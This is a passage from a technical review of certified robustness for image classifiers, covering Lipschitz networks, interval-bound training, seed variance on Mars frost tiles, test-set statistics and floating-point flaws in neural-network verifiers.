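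The larger LipNeXt also certifies fewer pictures at 108/255 than the smaller one, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. They fixed this by adding training pictures from a diffusion model. Generated pictures also help BRONet, a competing model with 68 million parameters, which goes from 42.5% to 54.5% at that radius. The 512-million-parameter LipNeXt is only 1.3 points better, so it is unclear how much of its result there comes from the architecture. The new architecture helps more at 36/255, where LipNeXt leads by 3.4 points, and in ordinary accuracy, where it leads by 5.5.

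On ImageNet, an 86-million-parameter BRONet trained with generated images reaches 40.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, half a percentage point less than a LipNeXt 23 times its size trained without them. Doubling LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters added only 0.9 points at radius 36/255 and 1.3 at radius 1, although Hu and colleagues describe the gains from scale as non-saturating.

Training is fast for networks of this size, partly because LipNeXt trains stably with 16-bit numbers. On a machine with eight H100 graphics cards, one pass through ImageNet takes 17.8 minutes for the 2-billion-parameter network and 8.9 minutes for the 1-billion-parameter one, compared with 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet. Hu and colleagues do not give the number of passes, so the total training time is unknown, but every 100 passes would take the largest network about 30 hours on such a machine.

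### Training with interval bounds

For l-infinity changes, most certified training uses interval bound propagation, the form of bound propagation that gives every value in the network its own lower and upper limit. The training procedure then applies the usual loss to an imaginary worst case, in which the correct label gets its lowest possible score and every rival its highest:

> loss = log(1 + Σ exp(highest score of the rival − lowest score of the correct label)),

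where the sum runs over all the rivals. Suppose the correct label scores 3 on the original picture and its only rival scores 1. The ordinary loss is 0.13. If the intervals run from 1 to 5 for the correct label and from 0 to 2 for the rival, the worst case is a score of 1 against 2, and the loss is 1.31. No single altered picture may produce both extremes, but the interval loss is never lower than the loss that the worst permitted attack would cause. Reducing it therefore reduces a limit on the damage from every such attack.

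The method constrains the network heavily because interval arithmetic doesn't account for cancellation. If two values inside a network are always equal, their difference is zero, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent. If each has an interval of width w, their difference is given an interval of width 2w. More generally, each layer multiplies the widths by the absolute values of its weights, so positive and negative weights both widen the result. Training can narrow the intervals only by shrinking weights, including those necessary for telling similar classes apart.

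Networks trained on tighter bounds usually turn out worse than those trained on looser ones, even though tighter bounds ought to do less harm. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) attributes this to the loosest bounds being relatively smooth and continuous, which makes the loss easier to minimise.

More recent methods therefore still use the loose intervals but rely on them less. SABR (2023) propagates a smaller box around an adversarial example instead of the whole permitted set. MTL-IBP (2024) takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss on an attacked picture. Neither loss is a true upper limit, so a low value doesn't prove robustness, and an exact verifier has to produce the certificates after training.

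### Older methods, properly tuned

All these methods have settings that trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, and researchers used to compare each method at a single setting. *CTBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Mao, Balauca and Vechev, showed that much of the recent methods' claimed advantage disappeared once the older ones got fair training schedules and tuning. But its tuning often favoured certified accuracy over ordinary accuracy.

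Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared whole Pareto fronts instead. A Pareto front is the set of settings at which neither kind of accuracy can improve without a loss in the other. For each combination of dataset and radius, a search program ran 300 trials of each method, choosing all the settings together. To save time, the search used quick, incomplete checks, and an exact verifier then tested a selection of the best networks.

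The table compares *CTBench*'s CIFAR-10 figures with similar points on the new fronts. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. IBP trains on interval bounds alone, and CROWN-IBP, from 2020, combines them with tighter linear bounds.

| Method | 2/255, *CTBench* | 2/255, retuned | 8/255, *CTBench* | 8/255, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
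| CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 52.5 / 34.4 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 56.1 / 34.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |

At 2/255, retuning shrinks CROWN-IBP's shortfall in certified accuracy against MTL-IBP from 7.3 points to 3.6, so about half of the apparent progress was due to poor tuning. One cause was that later researchers had dropped the gradual change from the ordinary loss to the certified one, a step that matters a great deal. Retuning also improved the newer methods, which still have a real advantage at this radius. At 8/255, all four methods certify about 35% of pictures, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress there has stalled.

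Even the retuned figures overstate how well the methods perform. Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using the test set, as is usual in the field, though they call this "clearly problematic". When they used held-out training images instead, every front at 2/255 got worse. Some of that drop may come from training on fewer images, but a buyer should still expect lower accuracy than the published figures.

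Verification also took a lot of compute. Verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours without changing the front. Kaulen and colleagues want researchers to aim for networks that take little compute to verify.

Lipschitz networks are already trained so that they can be certified. On a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, an l2 radius of 108/255 guarantees that changing every value by up to 1.95 grey levels won't change the predicted class. That covers almost the whole l-infinity set at 2/255, and the l2 certificate also covers larger changes to a few pixels. The largest LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of pictures at this radius, about nine points fewer than the best interval-trained networks at 2/255, but its ordinary accuracy is 92.7%, compared with their 80%. The comparison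 isn't equal, because LipNeXt used generated training pictures and is a far larger network, but a user choosing between finished models might reasonably prefer it.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Two methods from 2026 try to recover some of the lost accuracy through distillation. Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In both methods, the teacher was trained on attacked pictures, so it is accurate and hard to attack but hard to certify.

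De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the student so that the values in its last hidden layer on an attacked picture stay close to the teacher's values on the clean picture. It also trains the interval bounds on the student's values to stay close to the teacher's values. Melis and colleagues match the final label probabilities instead and add the ordinary interval loss. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, CC-Dist has an ordinary accuracy of 81.55% and a certified accuracy of 64.60%, while the method of Melis and colleagues reaches 79.21% and 65.08%. On Tiny ImageNet, CC-Dist also has higher ordinary accuracy, by 3.7 points, and lower certified accuracy, by 0.3 points.

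Melis and colleagues claim the best certified accuracy for standard networks, by an average of 0.37 points on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. That lead is too small to matter, because Kaulen and colleagues found that retraining with the same method but different random seeds could produce a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The claim also relies on comparisons with older tunings of competing methods. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, the retuned MTL-IBP reaches 30.67% certified accuracy, against 28.19% for Melis and colleagues' method, with almost the same ordinary accuracy. Distillation may well help, but nobody has shown how much it adds to a properly tuned method.

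SortNet, an older network designed to be 1-Lipschitz, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, well above the two distillation methods' 35.84% and 35.52%.

### Must accuracy suffer?

Mangal and colleagues expect no conflict in theory between accuracy and certified robustness, and an example with two classes shows why. Suppose that every cat picture lies at least 2ε from every dog picture. A classifier can score a picture by taking its distance to the nearest dog picture, subtracting its distance to the nearest cat picture, and halving the result. It labels the picture a cat if the score is positive. Moving the picture by r changes each distance by at most r, so the score also changes by at most r and is 1-Lipschitz. A cat picture is at distance zero from the nearest cat picture and at least 2ε from the nearest dog picture. Its score is therefore at least ε, and the classifier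 still labels it a cat after any change smaller than ε.

This classifier makes no mistakes and certifies every picture with one comparison, but building it would require every possible picture of a cat or a dog. Mangal and colleagues rely on a more general result by one of them, Leino, in which a simple Lipschitz check gives the exact distance to the boundary. They concede that an ordinary network needs more capacity to approximate such a function than it needs just to be robust. They also reject a well-known proof that robustness reduces accuracy, because it assumes that classes overlap, so identical inputs can have different correct labels.

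The LipNeXt results partly support them on capacity. At radius 1 on ImageNet, an earlier Lipschitz network with 51 million parameters had 18.8% ordinary and 14.2% certified accuracy, and LipNeXt improved both. But the trade-off is still large. Training the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt for radius 1 instead of 36/255 lowers its ordinary accuracy by 16 points.

The teacher and student models of Melis and colleagues allow a more direct measurement because both have the same architecture. On handwritten digits, the student is less than one point below its teacher in ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it is 9.46 points below at 2/255 and 19.86 at 8/255. Getting the proof at 8/255 also lowers observed robustness, with the student withstanding known attacks on 36.69% of pictures and its teacher on 41.99%.

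Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen and how much damage they do. The thresholds here assume that every attack on the teacher succeeds and credit the student only with its certified accuracy. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the student at 8/255 does better than the teacher only when more than 36% of inputs are attacks. At 2/255 the threshold is 13%. Few services are attacked that often. But if a successful attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the threshold at 8/255 falls to about 0.55%, which is plausible for a system that attackers have a reason to target.

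### Users who cannot retrain

Mangal and colleagues claim that certification belongs with certified training, which fits the evidence on deterministic certificates for each input in service. The teacher in the first example failed on all ten pictures, even with more than 16 minutes for each. Mangal and colleagues add that, at that scale, nobody had obtained meaningful l2 results by certifying networks after adversarial training.

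The claim is too strong as a general rule, though. A hospital that buys a finished classifier may have neither the training data nor permission to alter the classifier, and even a developer with both may not be able to afford hundreds of training runs to find good settings. Denoised smoothing works with a finished classifier, and Carlini and colleagues used it to get ImageNet results that no Lipschitz network comes close to. It needs too much computation per image for a video feed, but not for a few hundred scans a day.

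For developers who can train their own network on small pictures, a Lipschitz network takes little computation to check, and its radius covers a change of nearly two grey levels in every value at once. On full-size photographs, a radius of 36/255 covers a change of less than a tenth of a grey level per value, and an accuracy of 57% on unaltered images would probably rule the network out anyway.

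## A Mars frost classifier and what its test data can show

The Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter has returned far more pictures than anyone could search for frost by eye, so researchers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory train image classifiers to do it. Wronkiewicz's *ML-ready Dataset for Identification of Frost in Martian HiRISE Images* announced an open collection of about 30,000 labelled image tiles from the orbiter's HiRISE camera. Nobody is attacking a frost detector, so the purpose of a certificate would be to rule out errors from small disturbances such as sensor noise.

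In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) used these tiles to study how much certified robustness depends on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as a network's starting weights. They trained ten small four-layer networks on the Mars tiles and ten on MNIST's handwritten digits, changing only the seed within each group. They shrank the tiles to 28 by 28 greyscale pixels to match the digits, and stopped training once test accuracy reached 84% on frost and 99.4% on digits. They then ran an exact verifier on the first 100 test pictures at several l-infinity radii, with a limit of five minutes per check.

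The table shows how many of the 100 pictures the verifier certified. The grey levels are calculated assuming pixel values between 0 and 1. The last column gives the correlation between a network's results on the first 50 pictures and on the other 50.

| Dataset | Radius | In grey levels | Average certified | Standard deviation between networks | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
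| MNIST | 0.006 | 1.53 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 1.79 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 2.04 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 0.08 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 0.13 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 0.42 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 0.15 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 0.18 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 0.46 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 0.20 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 0.58 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 0.23 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.73 |

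Accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points on digits and 0.198 on frost. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gives confidence intervals. Their largest gains range from 2.04 to 9.85 points, all below the 11.8 for frost. Le and Cao conclude that results in the field are probably unconvincing.

### Why the networks differ so much

Some of the contrast with accuracy comes from the experiment's design, because every network stopped training at the same accuracy threshold and so their accuracies could not differ much. The networks may also have trained for different lengths of time, which could affect robustness. The count includes only proofs finished within five minutes, so a network can score badly because it is fragile or because it is slow to verify.

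The certified share also exaggerates small differences at some radii, because it counts only the pictures whose certified radius reaches the tested one, however narrowly the others miss it. On MNIST, the average share falls by about 59 points between radii of 0.006 and 0.008. In the middle of that range, if one network's certified radii are all 0.001 smaller than another's, its share is about 30 points lower. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a radius difference of roughly 0.001, or 14%. On frost, the share falls by about 6 points per 0.0001, so the typical spread of 6 points corresponds to a radius difference of about 15% at the middle radii. By this rough measure, the frost networks vary about as much as the digit networks.

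A bigger limitation is that none of the networks had certified training. In *CTBench*, networks trained on interval bounds certified an average of 55.32% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 2/255, with a standard deviation of 0.68 points over three seeds. The digit networks' average at 0.007 was almost the same, 54.3%, but their spread was about 40 times larger. They were tested on 100 pictures instead of 10,000, but this explains little of the difference in spread, because chance alone would produce a standard deviation of at most about 5 points.

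Other studies also found small differences. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) repeated interval-bound training with ten seeds on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and the variation did not change its conclusions. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) trained nine smoothed CIFAR-10 models at each of three noise levels. The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was between 0.40 and 1.86 points, and the certified results appeared to vary less at large radii. Le and Cao write that they know of no similar work on certified robustness, but these experiments are similar. The small differences suggest that the extreme variation occurs mainly in networks not trained for certification.

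The comparison with published gains is therefore not direct. Most of the 11 papers concern models trained or built for certification, including LipNeXt and SABR. A gain of 2.7 points means little if retraining typically moves the result by 29 points, but is quite convincing if retraining moves it by half a point, the largest standard deviation Kaulen and colleagues observed.

Even if the comparison were fair, the Mars results would not support such a broad conclusion. The 11.8 is the largest of six values, and the other five are all smaller than the gains in five of the surveyed papers. Le and Cao report that 11.8 is significantly larger than 8.5, the second-largest gain, with a p-value of 0.0456. A simple correction for picking the largest of six values would require a p-value below about 0.008. Ten networks also give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and by the usual formula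 the true value behind 11.8 could be between 8 and 22. Le and Cao are still right to ask researchers for confidence intervals, because readers cannot otherwise tell a stable method from an unstable one.

### Keeping the best of ten

A developer could train ten networks and keep the one with the most certificates. Le and Cao checked whether networks with more certificates on one half of their 100 pictures also had more on the other half. On digits they clearly did, but on frost the correlation between the halves falls to 0.31 at a radius of 0.0006. Le and Cao warn that the leading network may not keep its lead on new data.

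The weak correlation probably means that the frost networks differ little to begin with. When real differences are small, the accident of which 50 pictures fall in each half can hide them. A standard formula estimates the share of the variance in the full 100-picture score that reflects lasting differences between networks:

> share = 2r / (1 + r),

where r is the correlation between halves. An r of 0.31 gives about 0.47, so only about half of the variance reflects the networks themselves, and their real standard deviation is nearer 4 points than 5.9. For digits at 0.007 the share is 0.99. With only ten networks, even the 0.31 is uncertain, and the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

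Le and Cao also object in principle to choosing the best seed, because it tunes the network to the test set. That objection applies to reporting the best seed's score on that test set, but the developer can test the chosen network on fresh pictures and report that result instead. Each certificate is a proof about one set of weights, and it remains valid however the developer arrived at them. Variation between seeds matters more to someone who retrains regularly, because last month's score may be a poor guide to how this month's network performs.

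### Less than a quarter of a grey level

Le and Cao say they normalised the data but don't give the scale on which they measured the radius. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the table assumes, all the frost radii are below a quarter of a grey level. Two other common conventions would make them smaller. The radii would be half as large if pixel values ran from −1 to 1, and at most half as large if pixel values were divided by their standard deviation, because values between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5.

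An 8-bit picture cannot store changes that small, so the original is the only 8-bit picture in any of these certified sets. Shrinking a tile averages many pixels, and software that keeps the fractions could produce changes smaller than one level. But brightening a mid-grey tile by 1% changes each pixel value by about 1.3 levels, more than five times the largest frost radius.

The digit radii are larger, between 1.5 and 2 levels, but still tiny for MNIST. In Kaulen and colleagues' tests, networks with certified training were certifiably robust on about 94% of digits at a radius of 0.3, or 77 levels.

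### How much 100 pictures can establish

Even for a single finished network, certified accuracy on a test set is only an estimate of the rate over all the inputs that the network might receive. Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality as a way to connect the two. If n test inputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the future inputs, the chance that the measured rate is wrong by t or more is at most

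> 2 × exp(−2nt²).

Setting this to 5% and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n), the margin of error at 95% confidence.

| Test inputs | Margin either way, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 |
| 500 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 |

If a frost network certifies 62 of 100 tiles, its true rate could be between about 48% and 76%. This range is wide because the inequality behind it holds for every possible rate. Near 50%, the usual bell-curve approximation gives a margin of plus or minus 9.8 points for 100 inputs and 4.4 for 500. Small test sets remain common in smoothing research. For example, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* used 500 ImageNet and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

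The margins apply to a network chosen without looking at its results on these inputs. A developer who tests ten networks on the same 100 inputs and keeps the best needs a wider margin of 17.3 points, so that each of the ten estimates is ten times less likely to be wrong.

It is doubtful that the Mars tiles are independent. The tiles in JPL's earlier frost dataset, *Martian Frost in HiRISE Observations of Northern Mid-Latitude Craters* (2022), are pieces of larger frames, so neighbouring tiles show the same ground in the same light. If the newer collection has the same structure and its files are in order, the first 100 could come from only a few scenes. Results from so few scenes would be weak evidence of how the classifier performs elsewhere on the planet.

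### From certified accuracy to accuracy under attack

The theorem by Mangal and colleagues that question 5 relies on has a short proof, which makes it clear where each assumption matters. Let D be the distribution of ordinary inputs, and let D′ be any distribution that an attacker can create by changing each input by at most ε. Then, for a model F,

> certified accuracy of F on D ≤ accuracy of F on D′.

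The proof starts with an input x that F labels correctly and the scheme certifies. The certificate guarantees that F(x + δ) equals F(x) for any permitted change δ. If the true label hasn't changed either, F is still correct. This holds for every such input, so accuracy under attack is at least the share of inputs that are both correctly labeled and certified.

The first assumption is that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart. If a frosty tile and a bare one are closer than that, the tile halfway between them lies within ε of both. Certifying both tiles with their correct labels would require F to give the halfway tile two labels, which is impossible, so certified accuracy cannot reach 100%. Mangal and colleagues consider the assumption realistic and cite measurements of the distance between classes in standard datasets. It may hold less well for frost. JPL's annotators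 labelled the earlier tiles by majority vote, with a separate label for ambiguous ones, so two nearly identical tiles could end up with different labels.

The proof directly uses the second assumption, that the true label stays the same within ε of every input. Suppose a change within this radius can erase a thin layer of frost from a tile. A certificate for "frost" then proves that the model will still report frost after it is gone. The model counts as robust on that tile even though it misclassifies the altered version, so certified accuracy is no longer a lower bound on accuracy under attack. This can hardly happen at a radius of a quarter of a grey level, but it becomes more likely as the radius grows large enough to be useful.

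The third assumption is that future inputs come from D. If they don't, the percentage can be far off. Suppose a network certifies 80% of tiles on dark sand and 30% on bright rock. Its certified accuracy would be 75% on a test set with 90% sand, but 55% on a survey with equal amounts of both. Even MNIST, as Mu and Lim (2025) remark in *Get Global Guarantees*, is an unbiased sample only of digits written by American employees and high-school students.

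The theorem does not apply directly to Le and Cao's counts, because Le and Cao count certified tiles whether or not the network labels them correctly. If a network mislabels 16 of 100 tiles and the verifier certifies 77, as few as 61 may be both correctly labeled and certified.

### When the inputs change

According to Labelbox's *Evaluating terrain dependent performance for Martian frost detection in visible satellite observations*, a summary of JPL's research, frost's appearance varies considerably with the ground beneath it. The JPL team therefore divided its data by location to get less biased estimates of performance. A random split would put tiles from the same site in both the training and test sets, so the test results would give little evidence of how well the classifier works at new sites.

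The most direct measurement of certified robustness under such changes is in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021), which tested smoothed CIFAR-10 models on pictures with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. The average certified radius, counting misclassified pictures as zero, fell by up to about 55% under smooth changes such as fog, frost, snow and altered brightness, and much less under grainy ones. Other models, built to withstand corruption, stayed accurate on the same pictures, so the pictures were not too hard to classify. A likely reason for the drop is that smoothed models train only on grainy noise. Training on a wider range of alterations improved the average certified radius by 18.3% over other training methods.

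*Available Guardrails* (2026) uses test-set statistics for a different kind of certificate, which covers how often a system is right when it chooses to answer. Precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, fell to 75.3% when 30% of requests were outside the system's scope. Reweighting the data to match the new mixture restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting could not help when the correct answers changed but the inputs looked the same. Monitoring was also slow. When 2.5% of outcomes had shifted, it detected the change within 2,000 checks in only 11.3% of cases.

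The frost detector could face both problems. If a survey covers more rock than the test set did, JPL can measure certified accuracy separately on each terrain and recalculate the average for the new mix. If bright dust in a new region looks the way frost did in the old one, only new labels will reveal the error. The guarantee in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* has the same limit. It requires a bound on how far the inputs have moved and assumes that the relation between inputs and labels has stayed the same. Unlabelled data from the new setting cannot confirm that assumption.

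### Choosing by a benchmark

A different dataset can change the ranking of training methods as well as their certified percentages. In Kaulen and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP certifies about five percentage points more than plain interval training. On MNIST at 0.3, plain interval training is ahead, at 94.0% against 93.3%. Tighter bounds in training seem to help with the first combination of images and radius but not the second, and a user with frost tiles can't tell from either result which method will work better.

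A method that leads on a benchmark can also lead on other kinds of data. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) presents a smoothing method that had the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, faces and chest X-rays, although its developers ran these tests themselves. A benchmark is a reasonable way to choose two or three candidates, which the user should then train and certify on their own data.

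### Putting a radius in context

Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius conveys little by itself, so a developer can take a few simple measurements to help interpret it. The first is the distance from each test input to the nearest example of another class, in the same norm as the certificate. No scheme can correctly certify both members of such a pair at a radius of more than half the distance between them. If the largest pixel difference between a frosty tile and its nearest bare neighbour is 40 grey levels, the limit for the pair is 20 levels, and a certified radius of 0.23 levels is about 1% of that limit.

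It is better to look at several close pairs than only the closest one, which may be a labelling error or a duplicate. The smallest distances in a sample also tend to be too large, because a bigger sample could contain closer pairs. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of similarity, as the earlier example of a photograph shifted by one pixel showed.

The developer should also measure the disturbances the detector is meant to tolerate, for example by comparing pictures of the same ground taken under slightly different light. A certified radius smaller than the usual difference between such pictures offers no useful protection.

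If the main disturbance is geometric, it needs its own certificate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) examines a classifier's robustness to shear, a distortion that slants the picture. Out of 100 pictures that the classifier labelled correctly, the verifier certified 76 against shear of size 0.1 but only 4 at 0.2. Certified shares at several sizes are therefore much more informative than one, because the share can drop sharply just beyond the size tested.

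The radii tested on the frost detector are too small to cover even a 1% change in brightness, and 100 tiles are too few to support a claim about the whole planet. A useful figure would require networks with certified training and several thousand test tiles from sites left out of training.

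## Verified networks that misbehave on other hardware

A company that buys a trained network can run a verifier on it before accepting it. The verifier's proof usually assumes exact real numbers, but the company's program uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of every operation to a limited number of digits. Two machines that round differently, or add the same numbers in a different order, compute slightly different functions from the same weights.

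A network's outputs usually differ only slightly between computing environments, but someone can design a network to make the differences very large. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that it labelled 98.11% of test pictures correctly in one environment and 0.11% in another. They tried ten configurations of well-known verifiers on several such networks, and no configuration detected all of them.

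### Why the order of addition matters

Single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, keeps 24 significant binary digits. That is enough for every whole number up to 2^24, or 16,777,216, but just above that only even numbers fit. In single precision, therefore,

> 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 = 0,

because the computer rounds 16,777,217 back to 16,777,216 before it subtracts. If it subtracts first, 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1. Double precision keeps 53 digits, so both orders give 1, and the same trouble starts only at 2^53.

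A network may add up thousands of products to get a single value, and its weights file does not specify the order. Processors with many cores split a sum into parts and may combine them in a different order on each run. The order can also depend on the software library and how many pictures the program processes at once.

Rounding can also break properties that a proof relies on. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks apply to their internal values. SoftSign divides x by |x| + 1, so in exact arithmetic it never falls as x rises, but in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

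### A correct proof about the wrong calculation

Carefully designed verifiers account for their own rounding by computing an interval for each sum. They round the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact result. Szász and colleagues prove that it also contains the deployed program's result if the program adds in the same order and at the same precision, since each addition then keeps the program's value inside the interval.

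The guarantee can fail if the deployed program adds numbers in a different order from the verifier. Suppose the verifier computes 1 + 1 + 2^24 in single precision. Every step is exact, so the interval contains only 2^24 + 2. A program that computes 2^24 + 1 + 1 loses each 1 to rounding and gets 2^24, which is outside the interval. More elaborate forms of bound propagation have the same weakness, because on a sum of constants they reduce to interval arithmetic or something very close to it. The weakness also affects networks, since every network contains sums.

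A verifier could in principle use the order of addition that gives the lowest result, but no simple rule finds that order. Adding the largest number first, for example, does not always work. In single precision, 2^24 plus three copies of 1.25 comes to 2^24 + 6 in that order and 2^24 + 4 in the reverse order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the lowest result is NP-hard, as a very similar problem is. Verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't help either, because the proof then ignores the rounding errors that occur when the deployed network runs.

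The experiment started with a digit classifier trained to withstand l-infinity changes of up to 0.1. Altered versions of this classifier behave normally in some environments but shift every prediction to another label in others. The table shows how many environments triggered the shift and how many verifier configurations detected a problem. The eight environments for the order-sensitive networks cover every combination of two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images.

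| What triggers the misbehaviour | Environments where it appeared | Verifier configurations that caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Number precision | 1 of 2 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to catch | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

On a graphics card running PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, the easily caught network scored 0.11% when it processed pictures one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. The verifiers that missed an altered network generally certified 94 to 97 of the first 100 test pictures, as they had for the original. Two verifiers caught the easiest network to catch only because their order of addition happened to trigger the misbehaviour.

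The attacker in this experiment supplies the network and needs to know a lot about the buyer's computers. The hardest network never misbehaved in any tested environment, so it demonstrates a gap in the verifiers but not yet a usable attack. Szász and colleagues also say that the altered weights are "quite obvious to detect", and they do not offer a verifier that solves the problem. A buyer would easily notice a fall to 0.11% in the first test on their own machine. However, Szász and colleagues think an attacker could limit the misbehaviour to particular inputs, which an ordinary test could easily miss.

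### Bugs in the verifier

A certificate can be false because the deployed calculations differ from the verified ones, because the verifier contains a programming error, or because the verifier rounds its own calculations in the wrong direction. These faults need different remedies.

Programming errors in verifiers are hard to find because nobody knows the right answer to the hardest problems. If one verifier claims a proof that no other tool can confirm or refute, it may be better than the others or it may be broken. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training networks to have known counterexamples, so any verifier that certifies an input with a counterexample nearby is wrong. They chose a point near each of a set of inputs and trained the network to misclassify that point while resisting attacks everywhere else. They then discarded every chosen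 point that strong attacks could find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks.

The benchmark exposed faults in three leading tools. Using a default-style search, which splits the problem by the network's internal units, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave false proofs for all ten hidden counterexamples in two networks with average pooling, a common layer that replaces each block of values with its mean. The errors came from a software library that both tools use, which treated the blocks as if they never overlapped or left gaps. The library's developers have since fixed it. The 2023 version of Marabou, which had already given false proofs in that year's verification competition, wrongly certified 29 of 30 inputs across three other networks. Marabou's developers suspect its connection to an outside solver, but nobody has established the cause.

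Agreement between α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have been very weak confirmation, because both used the same faulty library. A lack of errors on the benchmark is also weak evidence, since a verifier that runs out of time can't return a wrong result. Zhou and colleagues allowed 100 seconds per input, and the tools often reached no verdict.

### Rounding in the verifier

Even a bug-free verifier can certify too large a radius if it doesn't account for its own rounding errors. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, tested this on linear classifiers, whose exact certified radius is the absolute value of the score divided by the norm of the weight vector. They computed the radius in ordinary floating point for 10,000 random classifiers at each input size. At the larger sizes, they found a misclassified input within the computed radius about half the time, because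 rounding raises the radius about as often as it lowers it. When they ruled out rounding errors in measuring the size of the attack, the rate fell to around 5%.

These failures disprove the guarantee, but they are of little use to an attacker. In one example, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925 and the successful attack had a length of 333.6087764918924. Jin and colleagues warn that errors can reach about 1,000, but the classifier they built to show this has input values in the billions and a certified radius above 10^16, so the relative error is still minute.

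They also tested verifiers on neural networks. They moved each digit image towards another class in steps of 0.00001 until the label changed, then ran the verifier at exactly that distance. An exact solver wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images (15.83%), and β-CROWN, the bound-propagation method in α,β-CROWN, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 on a much smaller network. The tests deliberately used distances at the very edge of the safe region, so a user who checks a fixed radius would meet such cases far less often.

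Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, dimmed photographs and digits until MIPVerify, an exact verifier, only just certified them. They then searched the certified sets for misclassified pictures, using five PyTorch routines for the same network layers, and found them in 82 of 320 cases. The certificates were the same for all five routines, but successes ranged from 8 to 32 out of 64 per routine, with the most for a fast routine that has larger rounding errors. So part of the problem came from the difference between the verified and deployed calculations, though the experiment does not cleanly separate this from the verifier's own rounding.

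Looser verifiers are safer here because the slack in their bounds absorbs small errors. In Jia and Rinard's tests, CROWN, an incomplete method, certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the dimmed versions.

Rounding outwards at every step fixes this fault. When Jin and colleagues did this for the random linear classifiers, the attack never succeeded. They left building it into neural-network verifiers to others. Jia and Rinard also consider solvers that use exact fractions, but expect them to be too slow. The solvers' results would also hold only if the deployed network used exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep-learning library that offered it.

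### Verifying the program itself

The most direct way to deal with a mismatch between mathematics and software is to verify the software. General-purpose tools can prove properties of C programs, including how they round. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers, from single functions to networks of up to 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time per problem.

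On average, the tools were right on 11% of the problems and wrong on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. Of the 1,018 definite verdicts, 225 (22%) were wrong. Almost all of these were false alarms, which waste time but do not let an unsafe network through. Only 10 of the 265 "safe" verdicts were wrong, and all 10 came from one tool, PeSCo.

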